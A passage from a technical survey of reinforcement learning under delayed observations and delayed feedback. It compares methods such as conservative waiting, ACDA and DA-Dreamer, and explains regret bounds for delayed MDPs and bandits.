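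The paper also takes Derman and colleagues' claim about rules that use only the current state and time step, and extends it to random delays that the agent observes. The red and green lamp example counts against this version too, because a constant delay is a special case of a random one. DEZ is unaffected because, like Delayed-Q, it uses the pending actions.

### Treating every delay as the longest

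The conservative agent of Lee and colleagues turns random delays into a constant delay. It stores each observation and uses it only when it is $D_{\max}$ steps old, even if it arrived earlier. If the longest possible delay is three steps, the corridor robot always acts on its position from three steps ago. Any method for constant delays then works without changes, and the agent needs no model of how delays vary.

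Lee and colleagues combined this agent with BPQL and tested it on six MuJoCo tasks, with all delays from 1 to $D_{\max}$ equally likely. With scores scaled so that SAC without delay gets 1, the agent averaged 0.91 for a maximum delay of 5, 0.81 for 10 and 0.48 for 20. The best competing method scored 0.63, 0.47 and 0.37. The results were close to those of ordinary BPQL with a constant delay of $D_{\max}$, as expected, since the agent faces the same problem in both cases. The remaining differences show how much the scores vary by chance. On HalfCheetah with a maximum delay of 20, for example, the averages were 3,727 and 3,063.

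This comparison probably understates how much waiting hurts performance. If the competing agents also had to use states in order, as the paper's model requires, their lag would soon have reached the maximum too. Drawing delays from a uniform distribution also makes long delays common.

Now suppose that 99 percent of delays are one step and 1 percent are 20 steps, independently of each other. The average delay is 1.19 steps, but the conservative agent always acts on a state that is 20 steps old. An agent that uses the newest state it has received acts on a one-step-old state 99 percent of the time, and on a state more than two steps old only once in 10,000 steps.

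In the two-state example where the state flips with probability 0.1, the agent with the newest state guesses correctly 90 percent of the time, while the conservative agent does so 51 percent of the time. The conservative agent must also track 20 pending actions, which gives the corridor problem about 17 billion augmented states, compared with 15 for a delay of one step.

The ordering rule alone would have almost the same effect. An agent that follows it falls 20 steps behind at the first long delay, after 100 observations on average, and never catches up.

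Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the conservative agent may learn inefficiently when very long delays are rare. They suggest setting the waiting time at a high percentile of the delays instead of at the maximum. If an observation has not arrived by then, the agent reuses the last state it used. In the example, waiting one step would give the agent a fresh state 99 percent of the time. This approach requires a known delay distribution and an environment that changes smoothly. Their experiments with uniform delays don't test it.

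*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) provides better evidence of how much waiting hurts performance. Its agent, ACDA, can't predict exactly when an action will arrive, so it sends a table with one row of actions for each possible delay. A small program on the machine picks the row that matches the actual delay and uses the later actions in that row at steps when no new table arrives. For the corridor robot, the row for a delay of two might be "right, stay, stay".

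To fill in a row, ACDA must predict which actions the machine will carry out before the table arrives. It assumes that its previous tables take as long to arrive as the new one. This works well when delays change slowly, but not when they change suddenly.

Wikman and colleagues tested ACDA on five MuJoCo tasks with 5 percent noise in the actions. They used three simulated delay patterns and two sets of delays measured over WiFi in a library and an office. BPQL and VDPO, a method that trains a delayed agent to imitate an undelayed one, acted as if every delay were the longest. The highest average scores during training with the library delays were:

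| Task | BPQL, longest delay | VDPO, longest delay | ACDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,423 | 2,347 | 4,381 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,209 | 4,159 | 8,369 |
| Hopper | 2,825 | 1,797 | 3,203 |
| Humanoid | 939 | 1,008 | 5,606 |
| Walker2d | 995 | 2,696 | 4,425 |

ACDA had the best score in 24 of the 25 combinations of task and delay pattern. The exception was Ant with delays modelled on a queue, where BPQL scored 3,074 and ACDA 2,898. Part of ACDA's lead came from the long waiting time used for the constant-delay methods. When Wikman and colleagues also tried shorter waits for those methods, ACDA was still best in 15 of the 25 combinations. Shorter waits improved some scores and worsened others, so a percentile cutoff helps only in some tasks.

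### Correcting a belief when late observations arrive

DA-Dreamer, a method by Karamzade and colleagues, uses both fresh and late observations. It extends Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model. This model compresses the agent's observations into an internal state and predicts how that state changes with each action.

For each past step, DA-Dreamer uses the observation to correct its prediction if the observation has arrived, and otherwise uses the prediction alone. When a late observation arrives, DA-Dreamer goes back to the step it belongs to and recomputes everything after it. In the lamp example, adding a late "heads" to a fifty-fifty belief would leave it at fifty-fifty, but going back to the missing toss and working forward again shows whether the lamp is on.

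The agent needs to store only the observations since the earliest missing one, and the computing time per decision grows in proportion to the maximum delay. The world model trains on complete episodes, in order, after all observations have arrived. The policy trains on beliefs based only on what the agent would have received by each step.

On MuJoCo tasks, Karamzade and colleagues compared DA-Dreamer with DCAC, with a method from Wang and colleagues (2023) called Encoding, and with Stack-Dreamer, which feeds the received observations into Dreamer without this correction. All delays in each range were equally likely. The scores include these:

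| Delays | Task | DCAC | Encoding | Stack-Dreamer | DA-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | HalfCheetah | 3,841 | 4,189 | 1,960 | 4,985 |
| 0 to 10 | Hopper | 2,395 | 2,374 | 2,694 | 2,251 |
| 0 to 10 | Humanoid | 1,063 | 552 | 522 | 1,854 |
| 0 to 20 | HalfCheetah | 2,145 | 4,243 | 1,045 | 2,959 |
| 0 to 20 | Hopper | 6 | 1,707 | 2,982 | 1,714 |
| 0 to 20 | Humanoid | 112 | 546 | 418 | 856 |

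Stack-Dreamer beat DA-Dreamer on Hopper in both delay ranges, and Encoding beat it on HalfCheetah with the longer delays, although Karamzade and colleagues write that DA-Dreamer consistently outperforms the baselines. Each observation in these tasks shows the whole state, so late observations add little information.

Camera images, which show only part of the state, are a better test. Karamzade and colleagues used four tasks for a simulated robot arm, with episodes of 50 steps. With delays of around 20 steps, DA-Dreamer pressed a button behind a wall in 91 percent of episodes, while an agent that treated the latest image as current succeeded in 12 percent. In a reaching task the rates were 100 and 25 percent, and both agents almost always closed a drawer. With delays of 0 to 5 steps, the simpler agent did about as well as DA-Dreamer on three of the four tasks. An agent that paused for each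 new image could close the drawer, but it succeeded at reaching in only 5 percent of episodes and failed at the other two tasks.

DA-Dreamer usually represents its belief with a single sampled state, so it may leave out other likely states. Using more samples improved the results only slightly. Karamzade and colleagues suggest that Dreamer's internal state already retains much of the information from earlier steps.

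### When delays change after training

An agent may encounter different delays in use than in training. Karamzade and colleagues trained agents with delays of 0 to 20 steps and tested them with delays of 0 to 10, 10 to 20, and close to 10. DA-Dreamer did much better with the shorter delays and only slightly worse with the longer ones. Stack-Dreamer hardly benefited from shorter delays and did much worse with longer ones. DCAC's scores changed little but were already low. DCAC also can't handle delays longer than those in training, because its list of pending actions has a fixed length.

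When DA-Dreamer was trained without delay and then used with delays of 0 to 10 steps, it scored 2,642 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,985 after training with delay. On Humanoid the difference was small (1,809 against 1,854). On HumanoidStandup the agent trained without delay did better, perhaps because the agent trained with delay had not finished learning. A world model can therefore be useful even if the delays aren't known in advance, but how much performance drops depends on the task.

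Changes in delay don't affect the conservative agent as long as the delay stays below the agent's maximum. It also gains nothing if the connection improves, which Karamzade and colleagues consider a weakness. They argue that a good method should do better with shorter delays, since otherwise one could lengthen them artificially.

### Observations that never arrive

A message lost by the network has an infinite delay, so no maximum delay covers it. Under the ordering rule, a single lost observation would stop the agent from ever using a newer one, so the agent needs a cutoff after which it stops waiting. DA-Dreamer also needs a cutoff, because otherwise it would have to store every observation since the lost one. After the cutoff, it can use the model's prediction for the missing step.

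When each observation shows the whole state, a loss matters only until the next observation arrives. If the network loses 10 percent of observations independently, the chance that it loses three given observations in a row is 1 in 1,000. Ramstedt and colleagues therefore discard observations that are older than a chosen limit, and recommend a fallback for the rare case when too many in a row exceed it. They also suggest that the robot send its total reward so far with every observation, so that the agent can work out the reward it missed by subtracting the last total it received from the new one. When observations show only part of the state, a loss can be permanent, as with the coin tosses and the lamp.

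Actions can also get lost. In Wikman and colleagues' method, the machine then continues with the remaining actions in its current row and repeats the last one when none are left. It ignores tables that arrive too late or out of order.

An agent that receives no further observations can still act on its model. For example, the corridor robot can drive right until it is almost certainly at the end wall, then move left once, which puts it on the dock with probability about 0.9.

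## How much more data an agent needs when it observes late

The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay, and planning time apparently must too. One might expect the amount of data needed to grow the same way, because an agent that doesn't know its environment has to try each action in each state several times. Derman and colleagues' table-based maze learner did need exponentially more episodes as the delay grew.

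If an agent uses what it already knows about the delay, the number of episodes it needs grows at worst roughly in proportion to the delay, and in some environments it soon stops growing.

### Many augmented states, few unknowns

Suppose the corridor robot doesn't know how often its wheels slip. With a delay of two, it has 45 augmented states and 3 actions, or 135 combinations. But it already knows how its list of pending actions will shift, so it only has to learn how likely each cell is to be observed next, given the last observed cell and the oldest pending action. There are 15 such pairs of cell and action. With a delay of ten, the combinations rise to 885,735, but the robot still has only 15 pairs to learn about.

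The robot therefore gets information about many augmented states from each observation. If it learns that a move right from cell 2 failed, this is relevant to every augmented state with cell 2 as the last observed cell and "right" as the oldest pending action. There are 3 such states at a delay of two and 19,683 at a delay of ten.

In 2007, Walsh and colleagues described two ways for an agent to learn from delayed observations. An agent that applies a standard algorithm directly to the augmented states must experience every one of them, so the amount of data it needs grows exponentially. An agent that learns the one-step transition probabilities and then builds the augmented model from them needs only a polynomial number of samples, but this doesn't reduce planning time.

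This explains the maze result, where the learner kept a separate estimate for each augmented state. Augmented SAC probably scores poorly at long delays for a similar reason, since SAC learns values directly and never builds a one-step model.

### Putting the bounds on one scale

A polynomial amount of data can still be very large, and later work made the bounds more precise. In these bounds, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $H$, $K$ and $D_{\max}$ are the episode length, the number of episodes and the longest delay, as before. The branching factor $B$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action. $\Delta_{\max}$ is the longest possible wait between the arrivals of two consecutive observations. Rewards are at most 1 per step.

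The results come from different settings, so they can't be compared directly. Guarantees for R-max and similar algorithms are usually PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) explains that such a bound limits the number of time steps at which the agent is not near-optimal. Regret is the agent's total loss, including small losses. If regret over $K$ episodes is at most $C\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode is at most $C/\sqrt{K}$, which falls below $\varepsilon$ after $(C/\varepsilon)^2$ episodes. A PAC bound also implies a regret bound, but often a weaker one. For instance, if the agent can make up to $C/\varepsilon^2$ serious mistakes and otherwise loses up to $\varepsilon$ per episode, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives a regret of order $K^{2/3}$.

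Authors also count the delay differently. In the bound of Chen and colleagues, $D$ is the longest delay plus one, so $D = 1$ means no delay.

Chen and colleagues also let the transition probabilities change from step to step within an episode, while Lee and Jamieson assume that they stay the same. Changing probabilities give the agent $H$ times as many distributions to learn, which normally multiplies regret by $\sqrt{H}$. Lee and Jamieson therefore divide Chen and colleagues' lower bound by $\sqrt{H}$, but they leave the upper bound as it is, which makes their improvement look larger by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. Leaving it as it is still seems fair, because without delay Chen and colleagues' upper bound is $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}$, which is what that type of algorithm normally achieves when transition probabilities do not change.

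The table uses Lee and Jamieson's setting and omits constants and logarithmic factors. Every row except the first assumes a delay of at least one step. An upper bound is a guarantee for a particular algorithm, while a lower bound limits what any algorithm can achieve in the worst case.

| Result | Assumptions about the delay | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard algorithm | no delay | regret at most $H\sqrt{SAK}$ |
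| The same algorithm on augmented states | constant | regret at most $H\sqrt{SA^{D_{\max}+1}K}$ |
| Walsh and colleagues | constant and known | polynomial number of samples |
| Chen and colleagues, upper bound | random, unknown distribution, at most one arrival per step | regret at most $H^{3/2}(D_{\max}+1)^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK} + H^4S^2A$ |
| Lee and Jamieson, upper bound | random, known distribution | regret at most $H\sqrt{\min(D_{\max},B)\,SAK} + HBSA$ |
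| Lee and Jamieson, upper bound | random, unknown distribution | the previous bound plus $H\sqrt{\Delta_{\max}SAK} + H\Delta_{\max}SA$ |
| Chen and colleagues, lower bound | constant | regret at least $\sqrt{HD_{\max}SAK}$ in the worst case |
| Lee and Jamieson, lower bound | constant | regret at least $H\sqrt{\min(D_{\max},B)\,SAK}$ in the worst case |

When the delay increases from 4 steps to 16, Lee and Jamieson's main term doubles if $B$ is at least 16, because $\sqrt{16}/\sqrt{4} = 2$. The agent then needs four times as many episodes to reach the same average loss per episode. Chen and colleagues' main term grows by a factor of about 21, since $(17/5)^{5/2} \approx 21$. For the standard algorithm on augmented states, the factor is $A^6$, or 729 with three actions.

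When the delay increases from 4 to 16 steps, Lee and Jamieson's main term grows only by half if $B$ is 9, and delays beyond 9 steps add nothing. If $B$ is 4 or less, the term doesn't change. The corridor robot has $B = 2$ because a move either works or fails, so its main term is the same for every delay of two steps or more.

### Lee and Jamieson's algorithm

Lee and Jamieson combine the augmented MDP with a standard technique for exploration. Before each episode, their algorithm computes a policy for all augmented states, each of which also includes the current step of the episode. Observations must arrive in order, but several can arrive at the same step, so the agent can catch up after a long wait. The algorithm works as follows:

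1. For each original state and action, count how often the agent has taken that action there and which states followed. All augmented states with the same last observed state and the same oldest pending action share these counts.
2. Work backwards from the end of the episode and estimate the value of each action in each augmented state. Add a bonus to the estimate, which is larger when the count is small.
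3. Play one episode, always choosing the action with the highest estimated value.
4. After the episode, wait for the remaining observations and update the counts.

The bonus makes the estimates *optimistic*, meaning very likely to be at least as high as the true values. Suppose the robot has tried to move right from cell 3 only once, and its wheels slipped. Without the bonus, it would estimate from that one attempt that moving right from there never works, and might never try again. The bonus keeps the estimate high until the robot has more data. Then either the move turns out to be good, or the estimate falls and the robot stops choosing it.

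If the agent has $N$ observations of what follows a state and action, the optimistic estimate is

$$r + \hat P V + \frac{20}{3}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat P, V)\,\ell}{N}} + \frac{400\,H\,\ell}{9N},$$

with a cap at $H$. Here $\hat P$ contains the observed frequencies of the next states, $V$ is the estimated value from the next state onward, $\hat P V$ is its average and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat P, V)$ its variance under those frequencies. The delay affects the bonus through $\ell$, which is roughly

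$$\ell = \min\left(D\log A + \iota,\ B\,\iota\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of pending actions and $\iota$ collects terms that grow only logarithmically.

The term $D\log A$ arises because the agent uses the same estimate to evaluate many different plans. What happens after "right in cell 2" matters for every list of later pending actions, each with its own values $V$. The estimate must be accurate for all $A^D$ lists at once. To limit the total chance of an error to 1 percent, the algorithm has to limit the chance for each list to 1 percent divided by $A^D$.

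The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the allowed probability of error. With three actions and a delay of 20, there are about 3.5 billion possible lists of 20 actions, but requiring the estimate to be accurate for all of them, instead of just one, multiplies the number of samples by less than six.

The other term, $B\iota$, comes from estimating the transition probabilities accurately enough that the average is right for any values $V$. The corridor robot only has to estimate the chance that a move works. Once it knows this chance well, it can evaluate any list of pending actions, however long. More possible outcomes mean more probabilities to estimate, so this approach needs data in proportion to $B$. The algorithm uses whichever requirement is smaller, and regret grows with the square root of the data requirement, which produces the factor $\sqrt{\min(D_{\max},B)}$.

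Chen and colleagues also share counts across augmented states, which avoids exponential regret. But they set their bonus as if the value of the next state could vary by as much as $H$ at every step, so the variances could add up to $H^3$ over $H$ steps. Lee and Jamieson use the actual variance and show that the expected total is at most $H^2$, because the total reward in an episode can't exceed $H$. They attribute the $\sqrt{H}$ improvement to this change and the $D_{\max}^2$ improvement to a new analysis.

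If the delay distribution is unknown, the algorithm also estimates how likely an observation is to arrive after each waiting time. Suppose that, after some state and action, the robot has waited at least two steps on 50 occasions, and the observation arrived at exactly two steps on 30 of them. The estimated chance of an arrival at that point is then 0.6. At each waiting time the observation either arrives or doesn't, so each chance is fairly easy to learn. But there may be up to $\Delta_{\max}$ of them for every state and action, which gives the extra terms in the table. The extra term that grows with $K$ can exceed the main one only if $\Delta_{\max}$ is larger than $B$.

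The agent must know some upper limit on the delay, but it needn't be accurate. Lee and Jamieson divide the allowed probability of error so that shorter lists of pending actions get smaller bonuses, and lists too long to occur don't add to regret. A robot that assumes a maximum delay of 20 steps when the true maximum is 5 has the same regret bound as one that knows the true maximum, though it needs far more computing time.

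### The CodeMDP

A lower bound is needed to tell whether delay increases the need for data or the analysis is too pessimistic. Chen and colleagues proved a lower bound, $\sqrt{HD_{\max}SAK}$, that grows with the delay, and they take it as a sign that longer delays make learning harder. The bound doesn't establish this, because the delay is no longer than the episode, so the bound never exceeds $H\sqrt{SAK}$, which is already the worst case without delay.

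Lee and Jamieson's stronger bound relies on an environment they call the CodeMDP. The agent lands at random in one of $2D$ states, each consisting of a position $i$ from 1 to $D$ and a bit $b$. It can't see where it has landed until it has chosen $D$ actions, each 0 or 1. Every action lowers the position by one. At position 1, the agent reaches a success state if its action matches the bit and a failure state otherwise. So an agent that lands in $(i, b)$ succeeds exactly when its $i$-th action equals $b$.

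The landing probabilities depend on numbers $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_D$ between −1 and 1. The agent lands in $(i, 1)$ with probability $(1+\theta_i)/(2D)$ and in $(i, 0)$ with probability $(1-\theta_i)/(2D)$. Each position is equally likely, and $\theta_i$ shows how strongly its bit leans towards 1. For $D = 3$ and $\theta = (0.6, -0.2, 0.4)$, the probabilities are:

| Position | Bit 0 | Bit 1 | Best action |
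|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.267 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.233 | 1 |

The best sequence is (1, 0, 1), which succeeds with probability 0.267 + 0.200 + 0.233 = 0.7. In general, the best sequence succeeds with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|\theta_i|,$$

which here is 0.5 + 1.2/6 = 0.7. An agent without delay sees where it has landed and always succeeds. The difference of 0.3 doesn't count as regret, because no delayed agent can avoid it.

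The learning problem arises when the agent can choose between several doors, each leading to a CodeMDP with its own $\theta$. Without delay, all doors are equally good, so the agent has nothing to learn. A delayed agent has to find the door with the most predictable bits, which is the one with the largest average $|\theta_i|$.

This average is hard to estimate because the agent observes bits, and the bits at different positions may be biased toward different values. Suppose $D$ is 100. Behind one door, every bit is a fair coin toss. Behind the other, half of the $\theta_i$ are 0.5 and half are −0.5, in an order unknown to the agent. The best sequence succeeds with probability 0.5 behind the first door and 0.75 behind the second. But if the agent has observed each position only once, it has a random-looking mixture of zeros and ones in both cases. It can tell the doors apart only by observing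 the same position several times and checking whether the bits tend to agree, which takes many visits when there are 100 positions.

Lee and Jamieson prove that estimating the average of $|\theta_i|$ to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $D/(\varepsilon^2\log D)$ observations, whereas estimating the success rate of one fixed sequence takes only about $1/\varepsilon^2$. They don't count the effort of finding the best sequence, because the difficulty of choosing the right door is enough to prove the bound.

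Placing the doors at the ends of a branching tree brings in the number of states, because the number of doors is then proportional to $SA$. Finding the best door takes about $DSA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, leaving out the logarithm, so after $K$ episodes the agent can't reliably detect differences smaller than about $\sqrt{DSA/K}$. The success state gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, so each wrong choice loses about $H$ times this difference. Over $K$ episodes, the total loss is about $H\sqrt{DSAK}$.

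The agent can land in $2D$ different states after choosing a door, so this construction needs a branching factor $B$ of at least $2D$. The theorem also requires the episodes to be long enough and the number of states to be more than four times the length of the hidden sequence, so it doesn't apply to a corridor with five cells.

In a lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Lee and Jamieson write that delays slow down the collection of relevant information. In the CodeMDP, however, a delayed agent has the same data as an undelayed one once an episode ends. The delayed agent needs more episodes because it has to know the landing probabilities to choose a door and a sequence, while the undelayed agent can see where it has landed.

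### When some observations never arrive

Chen and colleagues also study a problem in which each observation either arrives immediately or is lost, and the agent knows when one is lost. Loss hampers learning more directly than delay does, because the agent can count a transition only if it sees the states both before and after it. If each observation arrives independently with probability $\lambda$, the agent sees both states with probability $\lambda^2$.

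Their first algorithm considers every environment that fits the data and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. Its regret is at most of order

$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{-\log(1-\lambda^2)} \right\rceil \sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$$

plus a term of order $\sqrt{H^4K}$. The factor in front is 1 if 90 percent of observations arrive, 4 if half arrive, and 100 if only 10 percent arrive. So the agent can still learn with very few observations, but the bound grows in proportion to $S$ instead of $\sqrt{S}$.

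Chen and colleagues' second algorithm plans over augmented states and has a regret of order $H^4\sqrt{SAK}$ after enough episodes. It requires the chance of losing an observation to be less than $1/A$, so with four actions, more than 75 percent of observations must arrive. Each further loss in a row multiplies the number of possible lists of pending actions by $A$, but longer runs of losses are also less likely. When the chance of a loss is below $1/A$, the probability of a run shrinks faster than the number of lists grows. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents need a different strategy above this threshold but leave the question open.

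With ten states, four actions and about 94 percent of observations arriving, the better bound applies only after a million episodes.

### Where the guarantees stop

The bounds show how the need for data grows, but they can't closely predict how many episodes a particular agent will need. Lee and Jamieson's proof has a constant of 56 in the main term and 2,640 in the other. For the corridor robot with a delay of two and episodes of ten steps, the resulting bound is uninformative for roughly the first 100 million episodes, because it exceeds 10 per episode and the robot can't lose more than that. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, and a real learner would probably master the corridor far sooner.

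The algorithm is also impractical for long delays, because it must compute a value for every augmented state before each episode. An approximate planner such as Model Based Simulation would be much faster and could use the same shared counts, but the regret bound would no longer apply.

Chen and colleagues assume that, once the state and action are known, the delay gives no further information about the next state. This assumption would not hold for a robot whose radio often fails when its wheels slip. A long delay would mean the wheels had probably slipped, but an agent that relies on their model would ignore this evidence.

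Both papers also assume that the agent restarts after every episode and has received all its observations by then. Chen and colleagues extend their bound to endless tasks with discounted rewards, but only by cutting off each run once later rewards hardly matter. Neither paper's results cover a robot that can't be reset.

The most important restriction is probably that the number of states must be finite and small enough for the agent to visit them repeatedly. A robot with a camera rarely sees the same image twice, so it must generalise from similar images by *function approximation*, usually with a neural network. Lee and Jamieson prove their bound for a broader class of problems, in which one part of each transition is known and the other depends on a limited number of features. They believe this approach extends beyond finite state spaces. There seems to be no comparable regret bound yet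 for delayed observations with function approximation.

A result about late learning data suggests that such an extension may need new assumptions. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies one-step decisions in which the learner sees the current situation but finds out late how good its choice was. The learner can use its class of possible functions only through an oracle, a separate procedure that fits a function to past data. The paper proves that, without a further assumption about the oracle, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the delay is one round and the oracle makes no prediction errors of its own. The learner's average regret then never approaches zero, however much data it collects.

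## Learning from late data while the current state is visible

When the agent sees its current state, late learning data only postpone improvements to its policy. Suppose the computer that updates the corridor robot's policy receives the record of each ten-step episode five episodes late. If the first policy sends the robot left and never brings it back, the robot loses 7.8 per episode. After the first episode, it repeats this mistake for five more episodes because the computer has no data yet. The delay therefore adds 39 to the robot's total loss, and adds nothing more once the policy is right.

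The learner doesn't need augmented states either. The running time of the algorithm that Lancewicki and colleagues proposed in 2020 doesn't depend on the delay. Learning is difficult because the learner must keep choosing policies and exploring before it receives feedback on its recent choices.

### Drawing on stored rewards

The simplest version of the problem has no states. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, the learner repeatedly chooses one of $A$ actions, each of which pays a random reward with an unknown average. A round is then an episode of one step, so $K$ is the number of rounds. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, show how to adapt any bandit algorithm designed for immediate rewards. Their method keeps a queue of unused rewards for each action:

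1. Ask the original algorithm which action it would choose.
2. If that action's queue contains a reward, pass it to the algorithm as if it were fresh and return to step 1. This takes no real time.
3. If the queue is empty, play the action, put any rewards that arrive into their queues, and return to step 2.

Suppose rewards arrive three rounds late and the algorithm first chooses action X. The learner plays X in rounds 1 to 4, because the reward of round 1 arrives at the end of round 4. If the algorithm then chooses Y, the learner plays Y in rounds 5 to 8. During those rounds, the rewards of rounds 2, 3 and 4 arrive. The next three times the algorithm chooses X, it gets one of these rewards immediately.

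The method works because all rewards from an action are independent draws from the same distribution, so an old reward is as informative as a new one. The original algorithm therefore faces exactly the problem it was designed for. The learner plays some actions more often than the algorithm asked, but the surplus for an action never exceeds the largest number of its rewards that were outstanding at once. If $\Delta_a$ is the difference between the average rewards of the best action and action $a$, and $G_a$ is the expected value of that largest number, then

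$$\text{regret} \le \text{regret without delay} + \sum_a \Delta_a G_a.$$

With a constant delay of $d$ rounds, $G_a$ is at most $d$. If two actions have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and rewards arrive 50 rounds late, the delay adds at most 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the regret, however many rounds the learner plays. Without delay, the regret bound for UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, is about 1,106 after a million rounds. Joulani and colleagues prove that UCB1 can work without the queues, using whatever rewards have arrived, and its bound rises only to 1,111 with the delay.

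Random delays can be unbounded if their average is finite. $G_a$ is then roughly the average delay plus terms that grow slowly with the number of rounds. However, the delay must not depend on the size of the reward. If a shop learns of a purchase within a day but waits a month before recording that a customer bought nothing, the first rewards to arrive all come from purchases, so the queue is a biased sample.

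### Late records of whole episodes

In an MDP, the learner chooses a whole policy and doesn't find out which states and actions an episode contained until the record arrives. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this makes the queues hard to carry over. They propose two other ways to adapt existing algorithms that explore using optimistic estimates. *Active updating* computes a new policy whenever a record arrives. *Lazy updating* waits until the number of recorded visits to some state and action, at some step of the episode, has grown by a fraction $1/\alpha$ since the last update.

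If $\bar d$ is the average delay in episodes, the regret of lazy updating is at most of order

$$\left(1+\frac1\alpha\right)\times \text{regret without delay} \;+\; \frac{H^2SA\,\bar d}{\ln(1+1/\alpha)},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The policy changes only about $HSA$ times, because the number of visits needed for the next change keeps growing. At each change, about $\bar d$ records are still on their way, and each of these episodes can lose up to $H$. The product of the three is $H^2SA\,\bar d$. It doesn't grow with the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, so the delay again adds a cost instead of multiplying the regret.

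The added term, $H^2SA\,\bar d$, can still be large. For the corridor robot with a delay of five episodes, it is 7,500, far more than the 39 in the example above, because the bound allows for a similar run of mistakes at every policy change.

A larger $\alpha$ means more frequent updates. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound doubles the regret without delay and multiplies the delay term by 1.4. With $\alpha = 100$, those factors are 1.01 and about 100. For active updating, the delay term ranges from $H^2S^{3/2}A\,\bar d$ to $H^3S^2A\,\bar d$, depending on the original algorithm. For some algorithms, the main term also grows by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

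Although these bounds are better for lazy updating, active updating had the lowest regret in experiments by Howson and colleagues. They used a chain of up to 30 states, where only the far end gives a reward and attempts to move towards it sometimes fail. Average delays ranged from 0 to 500 episodes, drawn from four kinds of distribution. Lazy updating came close to active updating when $\alpha$ was large. These results suggest that the extra factors in the bound for active updating are artefacts of the proof, which Howson and colleagues say is true of the $\sqrt H$ factor.

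In the longest chain, regret grew linearly with the average delay, as the theory predicts. With lazy updating, it grew more slowly when $\alpha$ was larger. The paper describes this as expected, but its bound suggests the opposite because the delay term increases with $\alpha$, so the bound is a poor guide to choosing $\alpha$. One advantage of lazy updating with $\alpha = 1$ was that its regret depended least on the kind of delay distribution.

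If only the rewards are late, the added term should fall to $HSA\,\bar d$, because average rewards are easier to learn than transition probabilities. Howson and colleagues prove this for one algorithm, UCRL2.

### Losses that change from round to round

Old rewards may be useless if rewards change over time. Theorists study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the reward or loss of every action in every round before learning begins. Regret is then the gap between the learner's performance and that of the best single action in hindsight or, in an MDP, the best single policy.

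For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an algorithm designed for immediate feedback. Each copy makes a choice and then waits for the result, while other copies make the next choices. With a constant delay of $d$, there are $d+1$ copies, and each plays $K/(d+1)$ rounds. If one copy has a regret of $c\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds, the total is

$$(d+1)\,c\sqrt{\frac{K}{d+1}} = c\sqrt{(d+1)K}.$$

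A delay of 50 rounds thus multiplies the regret by about 7. Joulani and colleagues concluded that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems, but they had no lower bound to prove this for the case where the learner sees only the result of its own action.

The copies turned out to be wasteful because they don't learn from one another. Lancewicki and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues that the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{(A+d)K}$ for $A$ actions, a delay of $d$ and $K$ rounds. With ten actions, a delay of 50 multiplies the regret by about 2.4. The extra regret from the delay keeps growing with the number of rounds, which it doesn't do when rewards are random.

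### What total delay measures

When delays vary, the important quantity is the *total delay*

$$D_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} d^k,$$

where $d^k$ is the delay of round or episode $k$. It can also be found by counting how many earlier results are still missing in each round and adding up these counts. (The two can differ slightly, because some results may arrive only after the last round.) With a constant delay, $D_{\text{tot}} = dK$. But suppose that only one of 10,000 results is late, by 5,000 rounds. The total delay is then 5,000, while the longest delay times the number of rounds is 50 million. The square roots, which are what matter for regret, are about 71 and 7,071.

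The square root comes from a compromise about how fast to learn. Take one-step decisions in which the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the learner eventually sees the loss of every action. A common algorithm chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the sum of the action's losses received so far and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The proof by Lancewicki and colleagues compares this learner with an imaginary one that already has every loss, including that of the current round. The imaginary learner has a regret of at most $(\ln A)/\eta$. Each loss that the real learner lacks in a given round costs it at most about $\eta$ in that round, and over all rounds there are $K + D_{\text{tot}}$ such gaps. Hence

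$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \eta\,(K + D_{\text{tot}}),$$

and the best choice of $\eta$ gives $2\sqrt{(K+D_{\text{tot}})\ln A}$. With a constant delay of three rounds, $K + D_{\text{tot}}$ is $4K$, so the bound is twice as high as without delay. The learner has to learn more slowly, because by the time it finds out that it has overreacted, it has already acted on the mistake several times.

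Very long delays do limited harm because the learner can ignore the results that arrive very late. If the delays sum to $D_{\text{tot}}$ rounds, fewer than $\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$ results can be more than $\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$ rounds late. In an MDP with episodes of $H$ steps, ignoring these results adds at most $H\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$ to the regret.

### Adversarial episodes

In an adversarial MDP, the transition probabilities stay fixed but the losses can change in every episode. Lancewicki and colleagues proved in 2020 that late feedback can force additional regret of order $H\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$. Their algorithm nearly matched this lower bound when the learner eventually saw the whole loss table. When the learner saw only the losses along its path, their bound grew with the 2/3 power of $K$ and $D_{\text{tot}}$ instead of the square root.

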